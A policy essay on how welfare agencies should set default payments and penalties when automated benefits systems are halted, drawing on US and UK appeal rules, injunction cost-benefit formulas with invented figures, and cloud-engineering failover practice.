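| Social Security disability | Appeal and ask for continued benefits | 10 days after receiving the notice | She must repay the cash unless officials waive the debt, but not the cost of Medicare |
| Unemployment benefit, when the employer appeals | Nothing | None | The state may recover the money |

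Suppose a state notifies a household that its SNAP benefit will fall from $300 a month to $180 in June. If the household asks for a hearing in time, it receives $300 in both June and July while it waits for a decision, which the state must normally reach within 60 days. It has to repay the extra $240 only if it loses. If it misses the deadline, it gets $180 a month, and the state makes up the difference only if the household later wins.

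Ten days is short, especially because the SNAP period runs from the day the state posts the letter. Somebody in hospital that week could easily miss the deadline. A SNAP household with a good reason for being late can have its old benefit restored. A Medicaid agency may restore services if the request arrives within 10 days after the cut, and must do so in some cases where it made the cut without proper notice.

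The risk of repayment is probably a bigger deterrent in Medicaid, because care costs more than groceries. If a state wants to cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 37, care costs $20 an hour, and the hearing takes 13 weeks, she could face a bill of $4,940 for the disputed hours. She might reasonably accept the cut even if she thinks it is wrong. The Medicaid rule allows states to recover this money but doesn't require it, so a state could remove the deterrent by promising not to collect from people who appeal in good faith. The disability rules already come close to this. Under them, officials can consider waiving the debt of anyone who appealed in good faith, and they presume good faith unless the person failed to cooperate.

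Both programmes make exceptions that matter when software changes many cases at once. A Medicaid agency can stop the disputed services during an appeal if the hearing establishes that the only issue is law or policy. A man who says the software counted his diagnosis wrongly should therefore keep his services until the decision, but he may lose them if he disputes only the state's right to use the software. SNAP similarly limits continued benefits after "mass changes", but it restores the old benefit to a household that claims the state miscalculated its benefit or misapplied federal law.

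Medicaid rules also let an agency shorten the notice from 10 days to five if it has facts pointing to probable fraud and has checked them with another source where possible. The agency must still write before it stops services, and services continue if the person requests a hearing within those five days. California's unemployment agency gave people much less protection in its fraud freeze, writing to them only after it had stopped paying.

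### Suspending first in Britain

In Britain, by contrast, regulation 44 of the 2013 rules on Universal Credit decisions lets the DWP suspend all or part of an award when a question arises about whether the claimant qualifies or whether an earlier decision should change. The department does not have to hold a hearing first, and the regulation sets no deadline for answering the question.

Suppose a bank record suggests that Joan Pickering has £20,000, which is above the £16,000 savings limit for Universal Credit. The money belonged to her late mother, and Joan is holding it until she can divide it among the family. The DWP could suspend her £900 payment while it asks for the will and the bank statements. If she proves her case after six weeks, the DWP pays her what it withheld. Under the rule in *Goldberg*, she would have been paid throughout.

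The British approach has one advantage for claimants who turn out to be wrong. If the savings were Joan's, a suspension would have spared her a debt that the DWP could later deduct from her benefits. The DWP's guidance for older benefits tells officers to avoid causing hardship, but this protection depends on an officer recognising the hardship, whereas an American SNAP household can secure its payments by returning a form on time.

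The DWP can suspend payment even after a claimant has won, if it is appealing against the tribunal's decision. California had a similar practice until *Java*, but in Britain the party appealing also controls the payments.

Scotland has moved closer to the American approach for the disability benefits it runs itself. A person who challenges a decision to reduce or stop Adult Disability Payment can ask for short-term assistance, which makes up the difference until the dispute is settled. She normally keeps that money if she loses. This removes the main drawback of continued benefits in the United States, the risk of having to repay them, but it means the Scottish Government will never recover some payments.

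### Disruption against lost coverage in Arkansas

Courts also choose between defaults when they find a whole policy unlawful. In 2018 Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid to work or do other approved activities for 80 hours a month and to report their hours. Anyone who failed to meet the requirement in three months of a year lost coverage for the rest of that year, and more than 18,000 people lost coverage this way in the first year. The requirement needed approval from the federal health secretary.

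Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cancelled that approval in *Gresham v. Azar* (2019). His opinion begins with Adrian McGonigal, a 40-year-old who worked in the shipping department of a poultry company and got no health insurance from his employer. McGonigal lost his Medicaid after a problem with reporting his hours under a rule meant to encourage work. Without coverage, he could not afford his medicines. He then missed work through illness, and the company dismissed him.

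Boasberg found that the secretary had not properly considered whether the requirement would help Arkansas to provide medical coverage, which is the purpose of Medicaid. He then had to decide whether to cancel the approval or leave it in place while officials reconsidered it. The usual test, which another judge of that court set out in *American Hospital Association v. Azar* (2019), has two parts. A court looks at how serious the legal fault is, and at how much disruption it would cause by cancelling a decision that the agency might later make again. (A court that considers an injunction before trial uses a different formula.)

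Arkansas said that a halt would interrupt its efforts to collect data and to teach people about the requirement. Boasberg thought the harm to people who would lose their health coverage if the policy continued clearly outweighed that interruption. He was surely right on those facts, because the state could resend its letters later, but nothing could undo the harm to someone who had gone without medicine that spring.

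Disruption can weigh against a halt when the halt would upset payments themselves. The same court's *American Hospital Association et al* (2019) concerned the rates that Medicare, the health programme mainly for older people, paid hospitals for certain drugs. The judge found the rates unlawful but left them in force for the agency to correct, because cancelling them might have caused havoc in Medicare's administration. Those rates were part of a working payment system, whereas the policy Boasberg cancelled imposed a penalty and nobody's coverage depended on it.

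Boasberg's order cancelled the approval, sent the matter back to the health department and set a date for another hearing, but it did not restore anyone's coverage. People who had already lost Medicaid had to regain it some other way, whereas the regulators who halted faulty renewals in 2023 told states to reinstate the people affected. The ruling also no longer has legal force. *Gresham v. Azar* (2022), a D.C. Circuit appeal court order that followed a Supreme Court judgment, directed in May 2022 that the case end as moot because there was no longer a live dispute to decide. Boasberg's ruling is still a clear example of how a judge can weigh the two kinds of harm.

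### What the rules on AI require after a stop

Newer laws on artificial intelligence directly address switching systems off. Annex III of the European Union's AI Act (2024) lists high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

Under Article 14 of the Act, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a "safe state". Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must suspend it, and tell the supplier and the regulator, if it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

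Neither article specifies what claimants receive after the stop, so an agency could choose either a keep-paying or a stop-paying default. The Act does not define "safe state", but the purpose of Article 14 supports a keep-paying default for existing claimants. Human oversight is supposed to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and leaving people without money for food would work against that purpose. No court has yet had reason to rule on this reading, because the obligations do not apply until next year.

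Both articles were due to start applying in August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the date for Annex III systems is now 2 December 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the law changing the date took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain both articles.

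Annex III also puts granting and revoking benefits in the same category, although halting grants harms applicants and halting revocations protects existing claimants. An agency that uses one program for both could comply with Article 26 by switching it off, and so harm the people the article is meant to protect.

Much of the software that pays benefits probably falls outside the Act, whose definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Australia's four-week timer and the averaging behind Robodebt were rules of this kind, and so is an ordinary payment run. The Act would not have governed several of the most harmful failures in automated welfare, even if they had happened in Europe after 2027.

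In the United States, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that largely determine a person's access to government benefits. Where practicable, agencies must provide an appropriate fail-safe to limit the risk of significant harm. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices, unless a senior official grants a waiver. People affected by a decision should, where appropriate, have access to human review and an appeal.

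The memorandum does not address whether agencies should keep paying people once they have stopped a system. It also does not bind the states, which run Medicaid, SNAP and unemployment benefits from day to day, so it covers the Social Security Administration but would not have covered the Arkansas department that set home-care hours. State agencies still have to follow the older rules on hearings and continued benefits, which apply whether an official or a computer made the decision. Those rules protect claimants who have received notice of a cut, but they were not written for a payment run that fails when nobody has decided to cut anything.

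Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, before they first use a high-risk system, to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights and to describe what they will do if the risks materialise. A benefits agency could use this assessment to set out in advance which payments will continue after the system is stopped, for how long, and whether claimants will have to repay any excess. Article 27 does not require that much detail, so an agency could also comply by naming the manager responsible and explaining how to complain.

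## How to choose the default state

An agency that plans for halts has to choose a default state for each function before anyone knows how bad the fault will be. American judges make a similar choice when they decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until the trial. They have seen only part of the evidence, and either decision may turn out to be a mistake.

### The judges' rule

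The best-known formula for comparing the two mistakes comes from the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986), a federal appeal about surgical staplers. A supplier had treated its contract with a distributor as over, the distributor sued, and a judge ordered the supplier to honour the contract until the trial. The appeal court upheld the order. Judge Richard Posner wrote that a court should grant a preliminary injunction if, and only if:

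P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff, who is asking for the injunction, will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm the plaintiff will suffer if the judge denies the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm the defendant will suffer if the judge grants it. Only irreparable harm counts, because the court can remedy other harm after the trial.

Suppose a plaintiff has a 40 per cent chance of winning and would suffer $100,000 of irreparable harm without an injunction, while the defendant would suffer $50,000 with one. The expected harm from wrongly denying the injunction is $40,000 (40 per cent of $100,000), and the expected harm from wrongly granting it is $30,000 (60 per cent of $50,000). The judge should therefore grant the injunction, even though the plaintiff will probably lose.

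Silberman's *Injunctions by the Numbers* (1987) traces the idea to a 1978 article by the law professor John Leubsdorf. Posner presented the formula as a summary of what courts already considered, and said they could add harm to third parties to either side. According to Lynch's *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law*, a minority of US federal appeal courts have abandoned this "sliding scale", under which a plaintiff facing severe harm can succeed with a weaker case.

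### The rule adapted to benefits

The version below is adapted for benefits systems, has no legal standing and uses invented figures. A judge estimates the chance of being wrong about one case, but an agency halts thousands of cases at once, so e, the share of those cases that are wrong, replaces the probability.

An agency should halt adverse actions if:

e × h > (1 − e) × c

Here h is the average harm that a wrongful adverse action does to a claimant, and c is the average cost to the state of delaying a valid one. Rearranging shows that the agency should halt adverse actions when e is greater than c ÷ (h + c).

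If h is £100 and c is £5, the threshold is 5 ÷ 105, or about 4.8 per cent. If the agency is about to make 1,000 deductions and 5 per cent of them are wrong, going ahead would do £5,000 of harm in total to 50 people, while waiting would cost the state £4,750 on the other 950, so the agency should wait. If 4 per cent were wrong, going ahead would do £4,000 of harm and waiting would cost £4,800, so it should go ahead.

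For payments, the agency should halt if:

e × L > (1 − e) × m

The threshold is m ÷ (L + m), where L is the part of a wrong payment that the state will never recover and m is the harm to an entitled claimant whose payment does not arrive.

Suppose payments average £600, the state usually recovers half of a wrong one, and a missed payment does £300 of harm. The loss from a wrong payment (L) and the harm from a missed one (m) are then both £300, so the agency should stop paying only if more than half the payments are wrong. If thieves are claiming in stolen names and the state will recover nothing, L rises to £600 and the threshold falls to 33 per cent.

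On these figures, an agency that finds errors in 10 or 20 per cent of its cases should stop the penalties and keep making the payments. The thresholds differ because of the estimates of harm, so a large enough change in those estimates could make the thresholds equal. For example, a wrongful £5 deduction that staff can refund the next day might do so little harm that the agency should tolerate far more errors before halting deductions.

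L also needs to reflect the share of fraudulent payments that staff can find during the halt. If they would find only a fifth, the expected saving per fraudulent payment falls from £600 to £120, and the threshold rises from 33 to 71 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to real fraud freezes. California froze about 1.2 legitimate claims for every fraudulent one, so its freeze was worthwhile only if the permanent loss from paying a fraudulent claim was more than 1.2 times the harm to a claimant from freezing a legitimate one.

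### Longer halts and poorer households

The thresholds change with the length of the halt. If a two-day delay does £10 of harm to an entitled claimant, the agency can justify holding unrecoverable payments when only 1.6 per cent are fraudulent, provided staff can find all the fraudulent ones in two days. If they can find only a fifth in that time, the threshold rises to 7.7 per cent. A two-month delay might do £1,200 of harm, and two-thirds of the payments would then have to be fraudulent, even if staff found every fraudulent one.

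Delaying valid penalties also costs more as time passes. If c grows by £5 a month, it reaches £30 after six months, and the error rate needed to justify continuing to halt adverse actions rises from 4.8 to 23 per cent. An agency that knows only that a tenth of its deductions are wrong can therefore justify a pause of one month but not six. It should use the first month to find out which deductions are wrong, so that it can restart the rest.

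The estimates should also account for how little money claimants have. In the stapler case, the supplier was close to bankruptcy, and Silberman notes that both Posner and the dissenting judge thought the trial judge should have considered this. Economists use the elasticity of marginal utility to measure how quickly an extra pound becomes less valuable as people get richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* uses a value of 1.0 and cites other estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The guidance is about discounting future costs and benefits, so using the figure to compare rich and poor households today goes beyond what it covers.

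At a value of 1.0, a pound matters twice as much to a household with half the income. Joan Pickering has £1,300 a month, so if the average taxpayer's household has £2,600, the agency should double its estimates of h and m. At a value of 1.5, it should multiply them by about 2.8. The agency should make this adjustment only if the estimates reflect what claimants would pay to avoid the harm, since people with little money cannot offer much. If it has already raised the estimates because claimants are poor, adjusting them again would count their poverty twice.

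| Case | Inputs | Halt if the share of errors exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse actions, one-month pause | h = £100, c = £5 | 4.8% |
| Adverse actions, six-month pause | h = £100, c = £30 | 23% |
| Adverse actions, one month, claimants' money counted double | h = £200, c = £5 | 2.4% |
| Payments, half recoverable | L = £300, m = £300 | 50% |
| Payments, nothing recoverable | L = £600, m = £300 | 33% |
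| Payments, nothing recoverable, two-day hold | L = £600, m = £10 | 1.6% |
| Payments, nothing recoverable, claimants' money counted double | L = £600, m = £600 | 50% |

### Acting before the error rate is known

When a circuit breaker trips, nobody knows e, but the agency can estimate it fairly quickly by checking a random sample. If staff check 100 deductions and find 10 wrong, the true share is probably between about 5 and 18 per cent. All of that range is above the 4.8 per cent threshold for adverse actions. If they check 100 payments and find 10 wrong, the range is the same, but it is far below the 33 per cent threshold for stopping payments. At an hour a case, ten people could check either sample in two days.

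The agency still needs a default for those two days. Brooks (2023) argues that preliminary hearings are distinctive because the court can reconsider its decision later, so it should give weight to option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. An agency can still impose a sanction after postponing it for a week, but it cannot undo a week that someone spent without food money. Fraud can reverse the argument, because the state can no longer withhold money once a thief has withdrawn it.

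Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, is also sceptical of interim rulings that preview the final decision, which he thinks are useful only when errors and transaction costs are low. In a benefits halt, errors often do serious harm. The agency should therefore base the default less on an early guess about which decisions are wrong and more on which mistakes it can put right.

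A benefits agency should also require some evidence before it halts anything. If the harm from wrongly stopping a deduction is tiny compared with the harm from wrongly taking one, even a far-fetched allegation could be enough to stop every deduction in the country. Posner addressed a similar problem in a 1987 decision, quoted by Silberman, in which he wrote that courts should refuse an injunction to someone with almost no chance of winning, however strongly the balance of harm favours them. The agency could require one confirmed wrongful decision and a reason to think that others share its cause.

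Sampling doesn't work when staff misunderstand the law, because they will approve unlawful decisions. If Australian officials had checked a sample of their unlawful cancellations, they would probably have approved them. Someone outside the team should check the legal rule before staff check cases against it.

### Comparing harms without pricing them

Mullenix makes the strongest attack on Posner's formula in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* (1987). She argues that it "compels quantification of an unquantifiable process", because it is useless without numbers, and that the numbers make subjective judgements look objective. Judge Luther Swygert, who dissented in the stapler case, thought the formula offered "a seductive but deceptive security".

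Research on late benefits supports part of this criticism, because any value of m is still partly a guess. Leubsdorf accepted that hard figures were impractical, but thought the model still helped show which legal tests made sense.

An agency needs only the ratio between the harm of a wrongful deduction and the harm of delaying a valid one, which makes the choice of default much easier. If one deduction in ten is wrong, halting is right whenever the first harm is more than nine times the second. Officials can reasonably conclude, without putting a price on either harm, that taking £60 from a family with no money for food is more than nine times as bad as the state receiving £60 a month late.

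This calculation is less useful in close cases. If 40 per cent of payments are wrong, stopping them is right only if the state's loss on each wrong payment is more than one and a half times the harm to each entitled claimant. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it is, and a more elaborate calculation would not resolve the disagreement. The agency should look for a narrower or shorter hold instead.

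Whoever chooses the figures also has considerable power. Finance officials might set c too high and h too low, perhaps without meaning to. The agency could reduce this risk by publishing its estimates before a fault occurs and inviting claimants' organisations to challenge them.

### The debts that continued payment creates

Someone who receives too much during a halt may have to repay it, so continued payment can harm the people it is supposed to protect. Calling that harm d changes the test for stopping payments to:

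e × (L + d) > (1 − e) × m

If L and m are both £300 and repaying the debt would do £100 of harm (d), the threshold falls from 50 to 43 per cent. The agency can avoid that harm by writing the debt off, but it then loses the whole £600 and the threshold falls to 33 per cent. Forgiving debts therefore seems to strengthen the case for stopping payments.

But these figures are calculated as if every wrong payment should have been zero. In a halt of the award calculation, most mistakes are much smaller. When Joan's hours recovered, she was due £750 instead of £900, so repeating the last-paid amount would overpay her by £150 a month. Even if the state wrote that off, L would be £150 and the threshold 67 per cent, so two-thirds of awards would have to be that far out before stopping payments became the better choice. The threshold would be higher still if losing a £900 payment did more than £300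 of harm.

### Separate switches

An agency can follow these thresholds only if it can stop one function without stopping the others. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, warns that circuit breakers turn partial failures into complete ones. Brooker's example is a database split into three parts by customers' names. If the part holding names from A to H becomes overloaded, a single breaker can either cut off everyone, including customers whose records are still available, or let all requests through and do nothing about the overload.

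A benefits agency has the same problem if one breaker covers all its decisions. It should have separate switches for each function, and for different benefits and types of decision within a function. It should be able to stop reductions in an award while still allowing increases. The Arkansas ban on the home care algorithm did not separate the two. The agency may also need to stop decisions about one group, such as carers, if the fault affects only that group.

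Payments need the most protection from failures elsewhere. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* describes a design in which a system keeps doing what it was already doing when something it depends on fails. AWS divides its systems into a control plane, which makes changes, and a data plane, which does the daily work. In its computer rental service, the control plane sets up new machines and the data plane carries traffic for existing ones. Each physical machine keeps its own copy of the information it needs to direct that traffic, so customers' existing machines keep working if the control plane fails, though customers may be unable to start new ones.

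In a benefits system, the eligibility assessment and award calculation belong to the control plane, and the payment run belongs to the data plane. The payment run should therefore keep its own copy of every claimant's name, account, award and payment date. AWS gives two reasons for separating the planes that apply equally here. Customers usually depend more on existing services than on being able to start new ones, and the control plane is more likely to fail because it has more components.

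The stored copy is also useful when the payment run is working but the new amounts are wrong. Suppose a fault adds a zero to every award, so that Joan is about to receive £9,000. The agency must stop that file, but it can send last month's instead. Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic, describes a similar arrangement in *Code Orange*. After two global outages in late 2025, it changed its systems to reject a faulty new configuration where possible and use the last one that worked. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale". If there is no old configuration, its engineers have decided case by case whether traffic should continue with fewer features or stop.

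The agency's list should hold each person's award rather than their last payment, with deductions and one-off payments recorded separately. If Joan's last payment was £700 because of a one-month sanction of £200, copying it would sanction her again. Copying a payment that included £500 of arrears would pay the arrears twice. Staff should still remove people who have died or closed their claims.

An agency also has to decide whether to pay when its fraud checks are broken. After an outage in June 2025, Google planned to isolate its Service Control system and make it "fail open", so that requests continue if this checking system fails, according to CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage*. An agency could safely do the same for a pensioner who has used one bank account for ten years, but it would be riskier for a new claim or an account number that changed yesterday.

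### What to pay in the meantime

Fallbacks can make a failure worse. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by Jacob Gabrielson, describes an outage at Amazon around 2001. The shopping site showed delivery times from caches, which are fast temporary stores of data, and its web servers queried the main database directly if a cache failed. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server turned to the database, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses worldwide, because they used the same database.

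Manual assessment could fail in the same way. If software normally makes 5,000 decisions a day and staff can make 400, sending everything to staff adds 4,600 cases a day to the queue. After ten working days, 46,000 people would be waiting. Staff should therefore handle only the cases that no simpler method can cover, such as that of a disabled person who has just left hospital and needs care that night.

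For most people, the agency should choose the fallback that requires the least work. AWS's *Static stability* advises engineers that the most reliable recovery methods need the fewest changes. Paying people the same amount as last time requires almost no changes, while an emergency loan scheme requires publicity, applications and staff.

| Fallback | Whom it suits | Main weakness | Who should fund corrections |
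|---|---|---|---|
| Last-paid amount | Existing claimants | Goes out of date | The state absorbs any excess caused by the halt and makes up any shortfall |
| Provisional award | New applicants who have proved their identity | May be too high or too low | The state writes off any excess unless the applicant misled it |
| Advance | People who need more than the provisional award | Creates a debt | The claimant repays it, starting only after the halt |
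| Manual assessment | Urgent or unusual cases | Staff can handle only a few | The state, as with any ordinary decision |

The state should pay for most corrections because it controls the software and can spread the cost. Suppose 100,000 people with an average award of £900 a month keep receiving the amount they were last paid for one month, and a fifth of them are overpaid by an average of £100. Writing off the excess would cost £2 million, whereas stopping the payments would withhold £90 million from claimants. Claimants should still have to repay money they obtained by hiding a change in their circumstances, but not money they received because the agency could not process a change they reported.

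The money should come from a central reserve. If each benefit's managers had to cover it from their own budgets, they would have a reason to stop payments early or pursue the debts afterwards. Before a halt, the agency should also obtain the legal authority it would need to write the money off.

Gabrielson's main advice is to avoid fallbacks and make the normal system more reliable. If a fallback is essential, he recommends using it as often as possible, so that it works as dependably as the normal system. A benefits agency needs a fallback because claimants still need money while engineers repair the software. It could practise each month by paying a random group of pensioners from the stored list, choosing only people whose awards had not changed, so that they would receive the same amount either way. Staff need practice too. Cloudflare held a drill for more than 200 people in April 2026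 to test its emergency access to its own systems.

### A route for new applicants

A stored list leaves out people who applied after it was saved, so the agency should keep a way to claim that does not depend on its website. It should record the date of each attempt to claim and check identity in person or by phone, then make a provisional award based on a few facts it can confirm quickly.

Suppose Joan's neighbour has lost her job and applies during a halt. The agency checks her identity and confirms from tax records that her wages have stopped. It pays her £400, the basic allowance in the earlier example, and leaves help with her rent until later. If her full award turns out to be £700, she is owed another £300. If she was entitled to nothing, perhaps because of declared savings that nobody had assessed, the state loses up to £400.

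With L at £400 and m at £300, provisional awards are worthwhile unless more than 43 per cent of applicants are ineligible. The share might exceed that limit if an agency facing a wave of stolen identities paid without checking who people were, but it should be far lower once staff have met the applicants.

Care programmes can make provisional awards in hours instead of pounds. The agency should get its funder's approval in advance for a simple method, such as a fixed number of weekly hours for each broad level of need. Arkansas had no such method ready when a judge banned its algorithm.

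The agency must also pause claimants' time limits during a halt. During the British outage of November 2026, Citizens Advice told bereaved people whose reference number for reporting a death had expired to ask the registrar for a new one. Getting a new number is a nuisance, but a claimant who misses a deadline for returning evidence or appealing can lose their benefit. If a halt lasts nine days, the agency should extend every deadline that falls during or soon after it by at least nine days.

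### How long a default should last

Stored information becomes less reliable over time. In July 2025, engineers at Google Cloud disconnected the wrong switch and cut off part of a network's control plane. The network kept running on the information it already had, as its designers intended. Then its layout changed, the stored information no longer matched it, and the network began losing traffic.

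Some awards go out of date much faster than others. If 10 per cent of correct Universal Credit awards became wrong each month, 27 per cent of the stored amounts would be wrong after three months and 47 per cent after six. If only 0.5 per cent of pensions changed each month, about 6 per cent would be wrong after a year. The share of wrong Universal Credit awards would stay below the 67 per cent threshold for most of a year, but that threshold is for deciding whether to pay at all. Someone whose rent had risen would still receive too little every month.

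A reasonable limit might be one month for earnings-related benefits and six for pensions. When the limit expires, payments should continue while a named official either renews the arrangement in writing or approves a better one. If payments stopped automatically, a missed meeting could leave millions without money. The official should also have to publish the reason for each renewal, since a temporary default can easily become permanent, as Idaho's frozen care budgets almost have.

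When a blanket hold on payments expires, the default should be to pay. If staff have not found specific evidence against a claim within, say, two working days of the hold, the agency should pay it. This puts the burden of a slow investigation on the agency instead of the claimant.

### Restarting on a tested sample

Restarting everything at once can cause a second failure. CRN reports that in Google's June 2025 outage, engineers finished switching off the cause within 40 minutes, but in one large region the restarting programs overloaded the infrastructure. Google had to slow the restart down, and that region took almost three hours to recover fully. The equivalent in a benefits system would be to release six months of sanctions on the same morning, leaving claimants all trying to phone a helpline that could answer only a few of them.

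An agency can restart more safely by first testing the repaired software on old cases where staff already know the right answer. It then runs the software on a random sample of new cases, and staff check each result before it affects anyone. If they find no errors in 60 cases, the true error rate is probably below 5 per cent, or below 1 per cent if they find none in 300.

The larger sample is better for adverse actions. Halting becomes worthwhile at an error rate of 4.8 per cent, and a system restarted just below that threshold could soon have to be halted again. Even a 1 per cent error rate would mean 800 wrongful cancellations a year under the Australian rule, which produced about 80,000 cancellations annually. The agency should also take separate samples from small groups with unusual circumstances, because 300 random cases might include only one or two people who are paid weekly or have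 fled a violent partner.

The agency can then release decisions in stages, perhaps 1 per cent of cases, then 10, then half. AWS releases new software this way, starting with one machine, and Cloudflare sends some changes first to customers on its free service. A benefits agency should choose its early cases at random rather than copy Cloudflare's order, which would mean testing on the people with the least power to complain. It should exclude anyone for whom a mistake would be especially dangerous, and give everyone in the early stages a direct number for staff who can reverse a decision the same day.

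The agency should restart the functions that bring claimants money before those that take it away. Before restarting sanctions or deductions, it should write to the people affected and give them time to reply. It should drop penalties for things they could not do during the halt. Australia went further in October 2026 and cleared all its recorded failures before restarting. The agency should also correct the mistakes it made before the halt without waiting for claimants to apply, because many will not know that the decision in their case was wrong.

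### Recommended defaults

The table is for an agency that has built the separate switches and the stored payment list. The numerical limits come from the invented figures above, so an agency should replace them with its own.

| Function stopped | Recommended default | Condition that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the claim | Accept claims by phone or in person, and protect the date of the first attempt | Mass use of stolen identities: record the claim, but pay nothing until staff have checked identity |
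| Eligibility assessment | Keep existing awards; make provisional awards to new applicants; assess urgent cases by hand | Strong evidence that a particular claimant has died, emigrated or made a false claim |
| Award calculation | Repeat the last accepted award, without one-off deductions or arrears | A large reported change, which staff should enter by hand |
| Payment run | Send the stored list by a backup route | Signs that someone has altered the list, or more than about a third of the money going to impostors: hold for up to two days |
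| Checks for changes and fraud | Keep paying established claimants; make no new automatic suspensions | An active attack: hold flagged new claims and payments to recently changed accounts |
| Sanctions | Impose no new sanctions and postpone deductions for recent ones | The fault lies elsewhere, and claimants can still attend, explain themselves and appeal |
| Debt calculation | Send no new demands; preserve the records | A legal time limit is about to expire: register the debt without collecting it |
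| Debt recovery | Pause deductions for suspect debts and charge no interest | Staff have confirmed the debt independently, and repayment would not cause hardship |
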